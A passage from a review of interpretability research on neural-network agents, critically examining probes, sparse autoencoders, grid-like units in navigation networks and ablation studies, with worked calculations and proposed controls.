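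They then fitted two linear probes to activations from the middle of each network. One predicted whether the seeker was in the hider's view, and the other predicted whether the hider was visible to the seeker. As a control, they fitted the same probes to untrained networks with random weights.

| Version | Average steps survived (maximum 1,000) | Is the seeker in view? Trained / random weights | Is the hider visible to the seeker? Trained / random weights |
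|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 90.83% / 76.83% | 75.17% / 64.42% |
| Faster hider | 526 | 89.67% / 72.92% | 77.92% / 60.17% |
| Slower hider | 73 | 83.50% / 78.33% | 81.08% / 68.92% |
| Random seeker | 277 | 96.42% / 77.83% | 94.58% / 64.92% |
| Random seeker and maps | 291 | 95.92% / 79.08% | 95.00% / 71.17% |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 95.75% / 77.50% | 94.92% / 66.17% |
| Visibility reward and faster hider | 406 | 78.08% / 72.23% | 63.17% / 60.00% |

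Training improved the probes' accuracy on the hider's own visibility in every version, by between 3 points (the fast hider with the visibility reward) and 30 points (the random seeker). The random networks' scores of 60% to 71% are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not report how often the hider was visible. If it was visible in 60% of the images, a probe could score 60% by always predicting "visible".

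### Why better survival did not mean better decoding

Chen and colleagues plotted how accurately a hider's own visibility could be read from its network against how long the hider survived. They fitted a parabola, which peaks at intermediate survival times rather than the longest. Their explanation is that a fast hider can wait until the seeker comes close and then run, while a hider at a moderate disadvantage has to learn more about its surroundings.

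The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only one agent, the slower hider, supports the claim that too much weakness also harms the features, and its 81% accuracy is still above the basic hider's 75%. In the two pairs of versions that differ only in whether the hider is faster, extra speed lowered accuracy from 95% to 63% with the visibility reward but raised it from 75% to 78% without it. Survival time also depends on how hard each version of the game is, so it does not directly measure how well a network has learned.

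Another possible explanation for the basic hider's low score is that its images often did not show whether the seeker was watching. The basic hider tends to turn its back on the seeker and run, and without memory, its network cannot tell whether a seeker behind it is still watching. This explanation assumes that the probes used images from each hider's own games, as the differing scores of the random networks suggest.

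### Could the sight of the seeker explain the score?

A probe could predict fairly well whether the seeker sees the hider from whether the hider sees the seeker, without any information about the seeker's point of view. If the hider can see the seeker, no obstacle blocks the line between them, so the seeker also sees the hider unless it is facing away. It usually isn't, because it heads straight for any hider it sees.

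The results fit this shortcut well. In the three versions where the probe for the hider's visibility scored about 95%, the probe for the seeker's presence scored within two points of it. Across all seven versions, the two accuracies correlate at 0.89. The two lowest scores for the hider's visibility come from hiders for which seeing the seeker and being seen by it often don't coincide. The basic hider often runs with the seeker behind it, so the seeker sees it without being seen. The fast hider with the visibility reward follows the seeker from behind, so it sees the seeker without being seen. The second case is less clear because it was also hard to tell from that hider's network whether the seeker was in view.

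The comparison with random weights cannot rule out the shortcut, because training also makes the agent better at detecting the seeker. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control. It probes language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, then trains a second probe on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, so that the second probe can use only the position.

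In hide and seek, a researcher could test whether a probe detects more than the seeker's presence by shuffling the labels "visible" and "not visible" among the images with the seeker in view, and separately among the rest. Suppose the seeker is in view in half of the images, and the hider is visible in 90% of those and 10% of the others. The shortcut of answering "visible" whenever the seeker is in view then scores 90%, and so does a probe trained on the shuffled labels. A probe trained on the real labels would do better only if it used more information, such as which way the seeker faces. Chen and colleagues report no such test, so their score of 95% shows that the network carries information closely related to being seen, but this may be no more than the presence of the seeker.

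Some designers build another agent's point of view into their agent. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to hide objects in simulated rooms. For each possible hiding place, a simulated seeker searches the agent's internal map, and the agent favours places where the search takes many steps. The researchers added this component because they saw little evidence that standard recurrent networks could do the reasoning needed for perspective taking. Finding units related to the seeker's view in such a component would be unsurprising, and would not show that reward alone can produce them.

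### Reading partners' destinations

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier study from the Tartu group behind the food-competition agent. It looked for information about where other agents were going. Three agents share a flat space with three landmarks, and the reward is highest when every landmark has an agent close to it and no agents collide. Each agent receives 14 numbers giving its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units.

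After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the 25 time steps in an episode to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end.

The probes did very well on agents trained in the standard way because these agents favoured particular landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 ended up at landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could be almost perfect by always predicting landmark 3. The proper baseline for that agent was therefore 99%, not the 33% expected from guessing among three landmarks. Matiisen and colleagues removed most of the imbalance by training new agents and shuffling their order in every episode, which prevented each agent from relying on a particular partner's habits.

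With these shuffled agents, probes on the first hidden layer correctly predicted another agent's final landmark 50–70% of the time. Probes on the input and the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the actions were close to chance. The extended version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports 55–80% for the first layer, using only episodes in which each of the other agents covered exactly one landmark.

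The scores were above chance from the first time step. The extended version suggests that the probe may simply benefit from agents going to the nearest landmark. This could also explain why the first layer did better than the input. A linear probe cannot calculate distance from coordinates, because distance increases in both directions from a landmark. On a line, the distance between an agent at a and a landmark at m is

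|a − m| = max(0, a − m) + max(0, m − a),

so two ordinary units in the first layer are enough to make it linearly readable.

Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned a transformation that makes their partners' goals more explicit. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that networks with random weights already make many functions of the input linearly readable. Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers with the input, the actions and random noise, but not with an untrained network, so their study does not show how much of the improvement came from learning.

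The second layer may score lower because of what the task requires. An agent going to landmark 1 needs to know whether that landmark will be free, but not which partner will take landmark 2 and which will take landmark 3.

The researchers also tested agents with unfamiliar partners that each always went to one fixed landmark. When two such partners left agent 3's favourite landmark free, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes. When they left landmark 1 or landmark 2 free, the figures were 5% and 2%. With agent 3's usual partners, the figure was 48%. An agent that inferred its partners' goals and acted on them should have taken whichever landmark was free.

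This failure does not directly contradict the probe results, because agent 3 came from standard training and the probe results came from the shuffled agents. Over five training runs, the standard agents' success rate fell from 55% with familiar partners to 31% with fixed ones, while the shuffled agents' fell only from 43% to 40%. The shuffled agents may have used the information the probes found, but they could also have followed a simpler rule, such as avoiding landmarks that already had another agent nearby.

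In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could choose which of the two tasks its partner did. The agent could see its partner's position but not these speeds. At the start of an episode, probes on the agent's memory predicted the speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers. The memory probes became more accurate as the agent gained experience with its partner.

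Accuracy was much lower for agents that had trained with the same range of partners but could not assign tasks. The researchers conclude that agents learn about their partners when doing so is useful. But an agent that can assign tasks tends to give its partner the task the partner does faster, so the probe may partly detect the agent's own decision. Probes applied late in an episode to the food-competition agent would have the same problem.

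### What a probe leaves open

A probe is trained, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, introduced by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a version of this to networks that track whether a count is odd or even. It swaps labels between whole sequences, so that the labels of neighbouring steps keep their relationship. The real probes scored over 99.9%, and the control probes about 50%.

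This control guards against probes that fit accidental patterns, but not against probes that read a related variable, such as whether the seeker is in view. A low score is also weak evidence that information is missing. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the place tested. The fast hider with the visibility reward may have carried information that the probe missed. It followed the seeker from behind, which seems to require telling the seeker's back from its front, yet the probe on its middle layer scored barely higher than the probe on random weights.

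Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested whether a network uses the information that probes can decode from its activations. Their agent solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained probes to predict parts of the agent's future behaviour, then changed the activations just enough to change a probe's prediction and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

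A probe for the direction in which each box would move had an F1 score of 86, where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. Changing the probe's answer changed the agent's behaviour to match in 49% of cases. A probe for the agent's own direction of movement scored 72, but changing its answer worked in only 7% of cases. A probe for which box the agent would push next scored 74, and changing its answer worked in 5.5% of cases. The information read by the last two probes was present in the agent, but changing it in this way had little effect on behaviour.

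*Refit the Probe* warns that removing the direction a probe has found does not fully test whether the network needs the information, since another direction may carry it too.

### Information in a layer and tuning in a unit

A probe can read visibility perfectly from two units that each look like noise, as in the earlier example of v + n and v − n. If n is no larger than v, each unit instead looks partly tuned. Let v again be 1 for "seen" and −1 for "unseen", and let n be an unrelated fact that is also 1 or −1. Both values of each are equally likely, and v and n are independent. Suppose that two units have the activations

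h₁ = (v + n)/√2 and h₂ = (v − n)/√2.

There are four possible states.

| v | n | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

An observer who sees only h₁ knows the answer when h₁ is √2 or −√2, which is half the time. When h₁ is 0, both answers are equally likely. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%. To find the area under the ROC curve, compare each "seen" value of h₁ (√2 or 0) with each "unseen" value (0 or −√2). The "seen" value is higher in three of the four pairs and equal in the fourth, so the area is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The same figures hold for h₂. An observer who sees both units always knows the answer, because h₁ + h₂ = √2 v.

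A researcher who mapped these units one at a time would find two fairly good visibility units but no perfect one. Swapping one unit's value between situations would also mislead them. If v changes from 1 to −1 while n stays at 1, the activations should change from (√2, 0) to (0, −√2). Replacing only h₁ produces (0, 0), which never occurs in normal operation and lies exactly between "seen" and "unseen".

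Each unit's tuning becomes much weaker when more units share the information. Suppose the food-competition agent's 128 LSTM units carry 128 independent variables like v, each spread equally over all the units. The correlation between any one unit and visibility is then 1/√128, or 0.09, and the unit's ROC area is about 0.55. A probe that combines all 128 units still decodes visibility perfectly.

Some networks concentrate information in fewer units. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to play the video game Pong even though their convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. Only one to three of the 64 units in the first fully connected layer were active, compared with 55 to 64 when the convolutional layers were also trained. Silencing the active units reduced the agents to random play,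 as expected, because no other unit in the layer was passing anything on. Such a network gives researchers very few units to examine.

### Superposition

Units such as h₁ and h₂, which respond to more than one variable, are called polysemantic. Researchers often attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more variables, or "features", than it has units. Shi and colleagues distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. In the two-unit example, the directions for v and n are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each variable its own axis. The units are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the two units represent only two variables.

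Real superposition requires features to share directions. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, f₁ and f₂, that are usually 0 and occasionally 1. A single unit stores both as h = f₁ − f₂. Later units can recover them as max(0, h) and max(0, −h), which fails only when both features are 1. If each is independently 1 in 5% of cases, recovery fails in one case in 400. Yet a linear probe can explain at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. A feature can therefore get a mediocre probe score even when the network could recover it almost perfectly.

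Sharing helps only when features are rare. In this example, sharing causes fewer errors than storing one feature and ignoring the other only if each feature is 1 less than half the time. In the food-competition task, the Dominant can see the food in 58% of starting states, so visibility is a poor candidate for superposition. Whether the food is in a particular cell is a better candidate, because each cell contains the food in only one state in 25.

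### Sparse autoencoders

When variables do not line up with units, researchers can look for better axes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It converts a layer's activations h into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = max(0, Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the second keeps most latents at zero. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one understandable feature. They do not have to name the features in advance.

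However, it may not find visibility, as the two-unit example shows. Suppose that each latent's direction in D has length 1. With separate latents for v = 1 and n = 1, rebuilding the state (√2, 0) takes both, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent for "seen, with n = 1" can rebuild the same state with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with four latents, one for each combination of v and n. None of them represents visibility on its own, and their directions run along the axes of the original units. A probe trained on visibility labels would find the visibility direction.

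*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets. The agent learned first from examples and then from rewards. One of two hidden rules determines the correct bucket for each shape, and the agent must infer it from whether its moves succeed. One latent was active when the agent correctly put squares into bucket 2. Another was active when it began an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1, which is correct under only one of the rules. Both latents stand for combinations of facts, as in the two-unit example.

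For each shape and each bucket, Tan and colleagues selected latents that matched the agent's choice at least 80% of the times they were active. At least one of the selected latents was active in 79% of the decisions where the agent chose the shape, and in all of those where it chose the bucket. But when any of a bucket's latents was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because each latent added its own false positives. Tan and colleagues had also trained the latents to predict the agent's action scores, which makes it less surprising that some latents tracked the chosen bucket. They did not silence any latents to see whether the agent's play changed.

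Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 channels of each recurrent layer in the Sokoban agent. They found some understandable latents, but individual channels already represented the same things. For the agent's moves, the latents' F1 scores were on average 5.9 points lower than the channels'. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder on a robot's control network because information in that network, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several units.

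A sparse autoencoder can score well without finding the features a network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic of two tests, where some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, chiefly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

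They then trained autoencoders on a language model's activations with some parts kept at or near random values. These did nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90, for example, on how understandable the latents were. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from untrained language models can also seem about as understandable as those from trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that autoencoders with different random starting weights learn partly different latents. A latent that seems to represent being seen therefore needs an untrained-network control as much as a unit does, and it should also reappear when the researcher retrains the autoencoder.

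## Navigation agents whose tuned units may not matter

The best-known search for brain-like units in an artificial agent concerned navigation. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals that each fire when the animal is at any of many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists have proposed that grid cells help an animal track its position by adding up its movements (path integration) and head straight for a remembered goal. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) reported that similar units arise in a trained network and that an agent can navigate with them. Other researchers have since disputed why such units arise and whether units that look spatial matter.

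### Mapping a network that tracks its own position

The network received the speed and turning rate of a simulated rat wandering around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. A layer of 128 LSTM units fed 512 linear units, each computing a weighted sum of its inputs, and these fed the output. Through supervised learning, the network learned to match its output to the activity of 256 simulated place cells, each most active near one randomly chosen spot, and 12 head-direction cells, each most active for one heading. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of the rat's position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

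To map a unit, Banino and colleagues divided the arena into a 32 × 32 grid of squares and averaged the unit's activation over the time the rat spent in each square. They then slid a copy of the map over the original and calculated the correlation at every offset. If the unit's activation forms a regular lattice, the correlations have a central peak with six others around it.

The grid score measures this sixfold symmetry. The researchers took a ring around the central peak, rotated it in steps of 30°, and correlated each rotated ring with the original. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120° but not after 30°, 90° or 150°, so

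grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀),

where r₆₀ is the correlation after a turn of 60°, and so on. If the correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 at 60° and 120°, and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at the other angles, the score is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A perfect square lattice matches itself at 90°, so its score cannot exceed zero. The researchers repeated the calculation with rings of several sizes and kept the highest score.

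Keeping the highest of several scores raises the result for every map, even a random one, so the threshold must come from maps scored in the same way. Banino and colleagues cut each unit's map into its separate patches of activity, moved the patches to random positions and scored the result, 100 times per unit. Only 5% of the shuffled maps scored above 0.37, so they used that as the threshold. Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2%) exceeded it, compared with about 26 expected by chance. They also derived a threshold from 500 untrained networks, but kept the first because it was stricter. A further 10.2% of the units responded to heading and 8.7% to the arena's borders.

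When they retrained the network 100 times from different random seeds, 23% of units passed on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. But path integration alone was not enough to produce grid-like units, which emerged only with regularisation, here mainly dropout. Dropout silences a random half of the linear units at every training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them.

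### Whether the agent used the grid code

Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that had to find an unmarked goal in a simulated arena, using a first-person view. The grid network now had 256 linear units, of which 21.4% were grid-like. A second LSTM, the policy LSTM, chose the actions and learned from rewards. It received the linear units' current activations and a "goal code", a copy of their activations from the last time the agent reached the goal. In principle, comparing the two gives the direction and distance of the goal.

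The grid network was still trained with supervised learning, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm did not adjust its weights, so the tuning of its grid-like units did not arise from reward. Training on reward could only change how the policy LSTM used those units.

The agent earned 10 points for each visit to the goal and averaged 289 points per 90-second episode, compared with 238 for an agent that received the activity of simulated place cells instead. To test whether the agent used the grid code, the researchers replaced the goal code with the code for a random place in the arena, and the agent went straight to that place and circled it. This activation patching is convincing, but it replaced all 256 units at once, so it shows only that the agent steers by the layer as a whole, including the units for heading and borders. The same limitation applies to a version trained without any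 goal code, which scored 123, little better than the 112 of an agent with no grid network. Probes could also read the goal's distance and direction more accurately from this agent's policy LSTM than from the place-cell agent's, which shows that the information was present.

Only one experiment singled out the grid-like units. Banino and colleagues silenced the 64 units with the highest grid scores, a quarter of the goal code, and the agent averaged 126.1 points. It averaged 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter that spared strongly direction-tuned units, and 151.7 when they silenced 64 units with several patches of activity but no lattice. In those two comparisons the agent reached the goal about fifteen times per episode, so silencing the grid-like units instead led to between two and three fewer visits.

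This is modest evidence that the lattice units contribute more than others. The researchers roughly matched the patchy control units to the grid-like ones for number of patches, but not for activation strength or the size of their weights to the policy LSTM. The experiment used a single agent, the best performer, trained with a random 20% of its goal code silenced so that the lesion would not severely impair it. Banino and colleagues suggest that this training explains why the effect was small. Given the ordinary agent's 289 points, losing any quarter of the code seems to lower the score far more than the choice of quarter does, although the specially trained agent may have scored lower even when intact.

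### Where the grid units came from

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argued that grid units result from researchers' design choices rather than from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the type of recurrent unit, the activation function, the training algorithm and the required output. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few contained even one unit with a grid score above 0.8, although the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid units before.

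In their 100 successful retrainings, Banino and colleagues changed only the random seed, while Schaeffer and colleagues changed the design. The two findings are compatible because a result can be very stable across seeds and still depend on one setting.

The most important setting was the training target. Grid units appeared when the target for each output unit was a bump of activity around one place, surrounded by a ring of suppression. This shape was made by subtracting a wider bump from a narrow one. No grid units appeared when the target was a plain bell-shaped bump, or when the network had to output its coordinates.

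A short calculation shows why the ring matters. Any pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths, and in a plain bump the longest waves are the strongest, so no particular spacing stands out. Now take a bump of width σ and subtract a bump of width 2σ with the same total volume. The strength of the waves with wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength) is proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²).

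This is zero at k = 0 and highest at k ≈ 0.96/σ, a wavelength of about 6.5σ. If σ is 12 cm, waves of about 78 cm dominate. Three such waves crossing at 60° form a hexagonal lattice, so the targets already favour a lattice of a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing of the units' lattices grew with the width of the target. Each network also had only one spacing, whereas the brain has several groups of grid cells with different spacings.

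Real place cells have no ring of suppression, and they often have several fields, which differ in width. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets varied widths and several fields, the networks tracked position just as well but developed no grid units. Even targets of nearly the right shape did not reliably produce grid units. In a sweep of 1,086 runs with such targets, one run beat the grid scores that the best targets produced, but two others with the same settings and different seeds scored poorly.

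Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the link with path integration by using the mathematics of pattern formation to explain why recurrent networks that track position develop hexagonal lattices when their activations cannot be negative. Members of the same group also replied directly to the criticism. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, report their opponents' arguments that the theory already explained the failures, that grid units survive changes in the width of the target, and that even plain bumps can produce lattices, for which the group released code.

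Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the widths in the reply ranged only from 11 to 13 cm, while theirs ranged from 8 to 20 cm. In the released code, plain bumps produced square lattices, and only with a high dropout rate and particular training settings. When they changed those settings, the lattices vanished but the network still tracked its position. They also pointed out that Sorscher's group had itself obtained grid-like units in a network that received no velocity signal and only learned to reproduce the targets. That seems decisive against the simple claim that path integration creates the lattices, but it leaves open whether path integration shapes them in other ways.

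*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, gives path integration a narrower role. Training a network only to encode position well can produce hexagonal units, but their lattices point in different directions. Training it to path-integrate as well aligns the lattices, as in a group of real grid cells. The review also notes that hand-designed models update position using cells that combine a lattice with a preferred heading, and that none of the trained networks is known to use this mechanism.

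The grid score test may also be too easy to pass. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group had earlier found the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network indistinguishable from smoothed random noise. Smoothing leaves blobs of similar size at fairly even distances, and a few of them can form a rough hexagon by accident, especially in a small arena. The widest lattices in Banino's network, with a spacing of about 106 cm, repeat only about twice across the 2.2-metre arena. Shuffling moves patches to random positions and destroys their even spacing, so the shuffled maps may have set too low a threshold. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour even in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They conclude that the grid code is useful for many purposes, but a lenient criterion could also explain the finding.

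A close match to brain recordings does not settle the question either. One network of this family predicted the activity of neurons in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks with the best predictions simply had more varied activity. They measured this variety by the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the activity along its i-th independent direction. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, while one dominant variance gives a ratio close to 1. A regression with more independent signals to combine can fit the neurons better, whatever the units do for the network. The correlation between the ratio and the quality of the predictions supports this suspicion, but Schaeffer and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

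The reward in the food-competition task could act like the targets in these networks. Because the reward depends on visibility, a unit near the output that separates "seen" from "unseen" would follow almost directly from the reward rule. Researchers could check whether such a unit depends on the rule by training other agents with rewards that also vary with, say, the size of the food.

### Spatial units in networks that never navigated

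A network may even contain apparently spatial units without any spatial training. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for such units in networks that classify photographs. They built a virtual laboratory and took pictures in 24 directions from each point on a 17 × 17 grid, for a total of 6,936 views. They fed these views to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and to a vision transformer. They tested each network both with weights trained to recognise objects and with random weights.

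Linear regression on a layer's activations could estimate the viewer's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall. The researchers fitted it to the views from 30% of the locations and tested it on the others. The errors were well below those from guessing at random or always naming the centre, even for networks with random weights, although training reduced the errors in VGG-16. The regression works because views from neighbouring points look alike, so most functions of the image change gradually as the viewer moves, and a weighted sum of many such functions can recover the position.

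Luo and colleagues then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience, including Banino's measures for heading and borders. Many units in VGG-16 qualified as place, head-direction or border cells, and most responded to more than one of these variables. Untrained networks also contained units of these kinds, so a network can have units that meet the criteria without having learned to navigate, or having learned anything.

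To test whether these units mattered, the researchers removed the highest-scoring units of each type and refitted the regression. The errors hardly rose even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original regression raised the errors more, though the regression could still recover some spatial information. The units that carried the most useful information were thus often not the ones with the clearest maps.

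This experiment tests what information the units carry, not whether the network uses it. The researchers fitted a new regression after each removal, so it could draw on whatever units remained. In an ablation, the later layers keep their old weights, so a network could depend heavily on its place-like units even though a newly fitted readout would work without them. The object-recognition networks also had no spatial task, so their units had no navigation to support.

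In the reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, one reviewer wrote that only silencing the tuned units of an agent performing a navigation task could show whether those units have a special role. The same reviewer noted that place units whose activity did not depend on heading were a small minority in the network, unlike in the hippocampus, and that the criteria for classifying units seemed looser than those for real neurons. Another suspected that distinctive features of the virtual room made location easy to decode. The analysis did not include grid cells, the most specialised of the spatial cells. Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis for others to rule out, not a model of the brain. The study is persuasive as a null hypothesis, but it does not justify calling spatial cells in animals superfluous.

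### Selective units and important units

Research on image classifiers addresses the relation between tuning and importance more directly, because researchers silenced units without changing the rest of the network. In the photograph classifier, Morcos and colleagues found that more selective units tended to matter less, but most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and importance were unrelated. They also found that networks that depended less on any single direction in their activations did better on new images.

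Other ablations produced different results. *Selectivity considered harmful* recounts that Amjad and colleagues (2018) got the same result as Morcos when they silenced one unit at a time, but that silencing units cumulatively suggested selectivity is beneficial. Ukita (2018) studied selectivity for edge orientation rather than object class, and found that silencing the most orientation-selective units reduced accuracy more than silencing less selective ones. The importance of tuned units thus seems to depend on what they are tuned to. Many later computations use orientation, whereas a unit in an early layer that responds to a single class may contribute little to the rest of the network. The food-competition agent would use visibility to make its choice, so the orientation result is the closer analogy.

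Redundancy could explain why single and cumulative ablation give conflicting results. Suppose units A and B are both 1 when the Dominant cannot see the food and 0 when it can, and the agent approaches the food if A + B is greater than 0.5. Silencing either unit leaves a sum of 1 for unseen food, so the agent's behavior doesn't change. Silencing both leaves a sum of 0, so the agent never approaches the food. Each unit therefore appears useless when tested alone, even though the two together determine every choice. If the threshold were 1.5, silencing either unit would do as much damage as silencing both.

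Swapping a unit's value can reveal effects that ablation misses. With the threshold at 0.5, setting A to 1 when the Dominant sees the food raises the sum from 0 to 1, so the agent goes for forbidden food. One unit is enough to cause the approach, even though neither is necessary. With the threshold at 1.5, the same swap does nothing, while ablation has its full effect. Researchers therefore need both tests. It also helps to silence the units one after another, in every possible order, and average the damage each one adds. In this example, this method assigns each unit half the total effect at either threshold.

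Dropout encourages this kind of redundancy because it disables random units throughout training, so a network performs better if it spreads its signals across many units. Banino's grid network and the agent in the lesion experiment were both trained with dropout, so the lesion may have had only a modest effect because other units carried the same signals, rather than because the lesioned units were unimportant.

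*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that Leavitt and Morcos's penalty on selective units, which tests what a network needs in order to learn, also helped classifiers cope with natural corruptions of their images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that encouraging selectivity makes classifiers more resistant to images altered to fool them. It also finds that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data. A unit might therefore help an agent learn the task but contribute little after training. Silencing units at several points during training, as well as at the end, could detect this.

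### What a visibility unit would have to survive

These disputes suggest that researchers should first compare the food-competition agent with untrained networks of the same design. If a threshold lets 5% of untrained units pass, and the units are independent, a random layer of 32 units has an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of containing at least one apparent visibility unit. A researcher who reports the best unit in the trained layer should therefore compare it with the best unit in each of several hundred random layers. The random networks should receive the same starting states as the trained one, because unevenness in those states can produce selectivity.

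Researchers need to set the score, the threshold and the layer before the search. Otherwise they have a lot of freedom. With the grid score, for example, they can choose the ring, the null distribution and the cut-off, which was 0.37 for Banino and 0.8 for Schaeffer. They could develop the criterion on two or three agents and apply it unchanged to new ones.

The unit should also reappear in agents trained with other random seeds. Its position in the layer will differ, so the researcher has to recognise it by its joint map. If all seven of the agents that Labash and colleagues trained contained one, we could be 95% confident that at least 65% of agents trained in the same way do (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). If all 100 of Banino's retrainings produced one, that figure would be 97%. Neither figure applies to agents with a different design, so the researcher should also vary the size of the layers, the activation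 function and the reward.

Finally, silencing the unit should do more damage than silencing units matched to it in activation and outgoing weights. The researcher must choose the unit by its map before seeing the damage. Even then, a unit picked at random has a 1 in 32 chance of being the most damaging of 32, so a result from a single agent is weak evidence. The same result in seven separately trained agents would be very hard to attribute to luck.

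## Interacting agents with partner-related units silenced

The navigation agents had no other agent to deal with, and nobody silenced units in the interacting agents whose layers carried social information. In two studies, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led by Weizhe Hong and Jonathan Kao, trained pairs of agents by reward, looked for activity related to the partner, removed that activity and measured the effect on the agents' behaviour. Both studies also recorded neurons in pairs of mice doing something comparable.

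### A chaser and an explorer

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) put two agents on a 10 × 10 grid. One agent, the explorer, tries to enter new cells, and the other, the chaser, tries to obstruct the explorer by colliding with it. Each agent has a 7 × 7 field of vision. Its input is two lists of 100 numbers, one marking its own cell and the other marking its partner's. The second list is all zeros when the partner is out of view.

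The input goes to 256 recurrent units, which are simpler than LSTM cells because they have no gates. From these units, the network computes scores for the four possible moves and an estimate of future reward. The researchers trained ten pairs of agents from different random weights, and the two agents in a pair shared no weights. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. Training lasted 20,000 iterations of 4,000 steps, or 80 million steps, four times as many as for the food-competition agent.

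Trained chasers moved towards the explorer, collided with it more often and kept it in view for longer. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained "non-social" pairs that received no reward for collisions and were not given each other's position. These agents learned to enter new cells, but collided no more often than untrained ones.

### Shared and unique dimensions

Zhang and colleagues began by looking for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two networks, not by mapping single units. Each pattern, or "dimension", is a weighted sum of many units' activations.

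They first rescaled each unit's activation to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let X be the table of the chaser's activations, with a row for each unit and a column for each of T time steps, and let Y be the same table for the explorer. The cross-covariance matrix is

C = XYᵀ/T.

The entry in row i and column j is the correlation between the chaser's unit i and the explorer's unit j. With 256 units in each network, there are 65,536 such correlations. Singular value decomposition then rewrites the matrix as

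C = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ.

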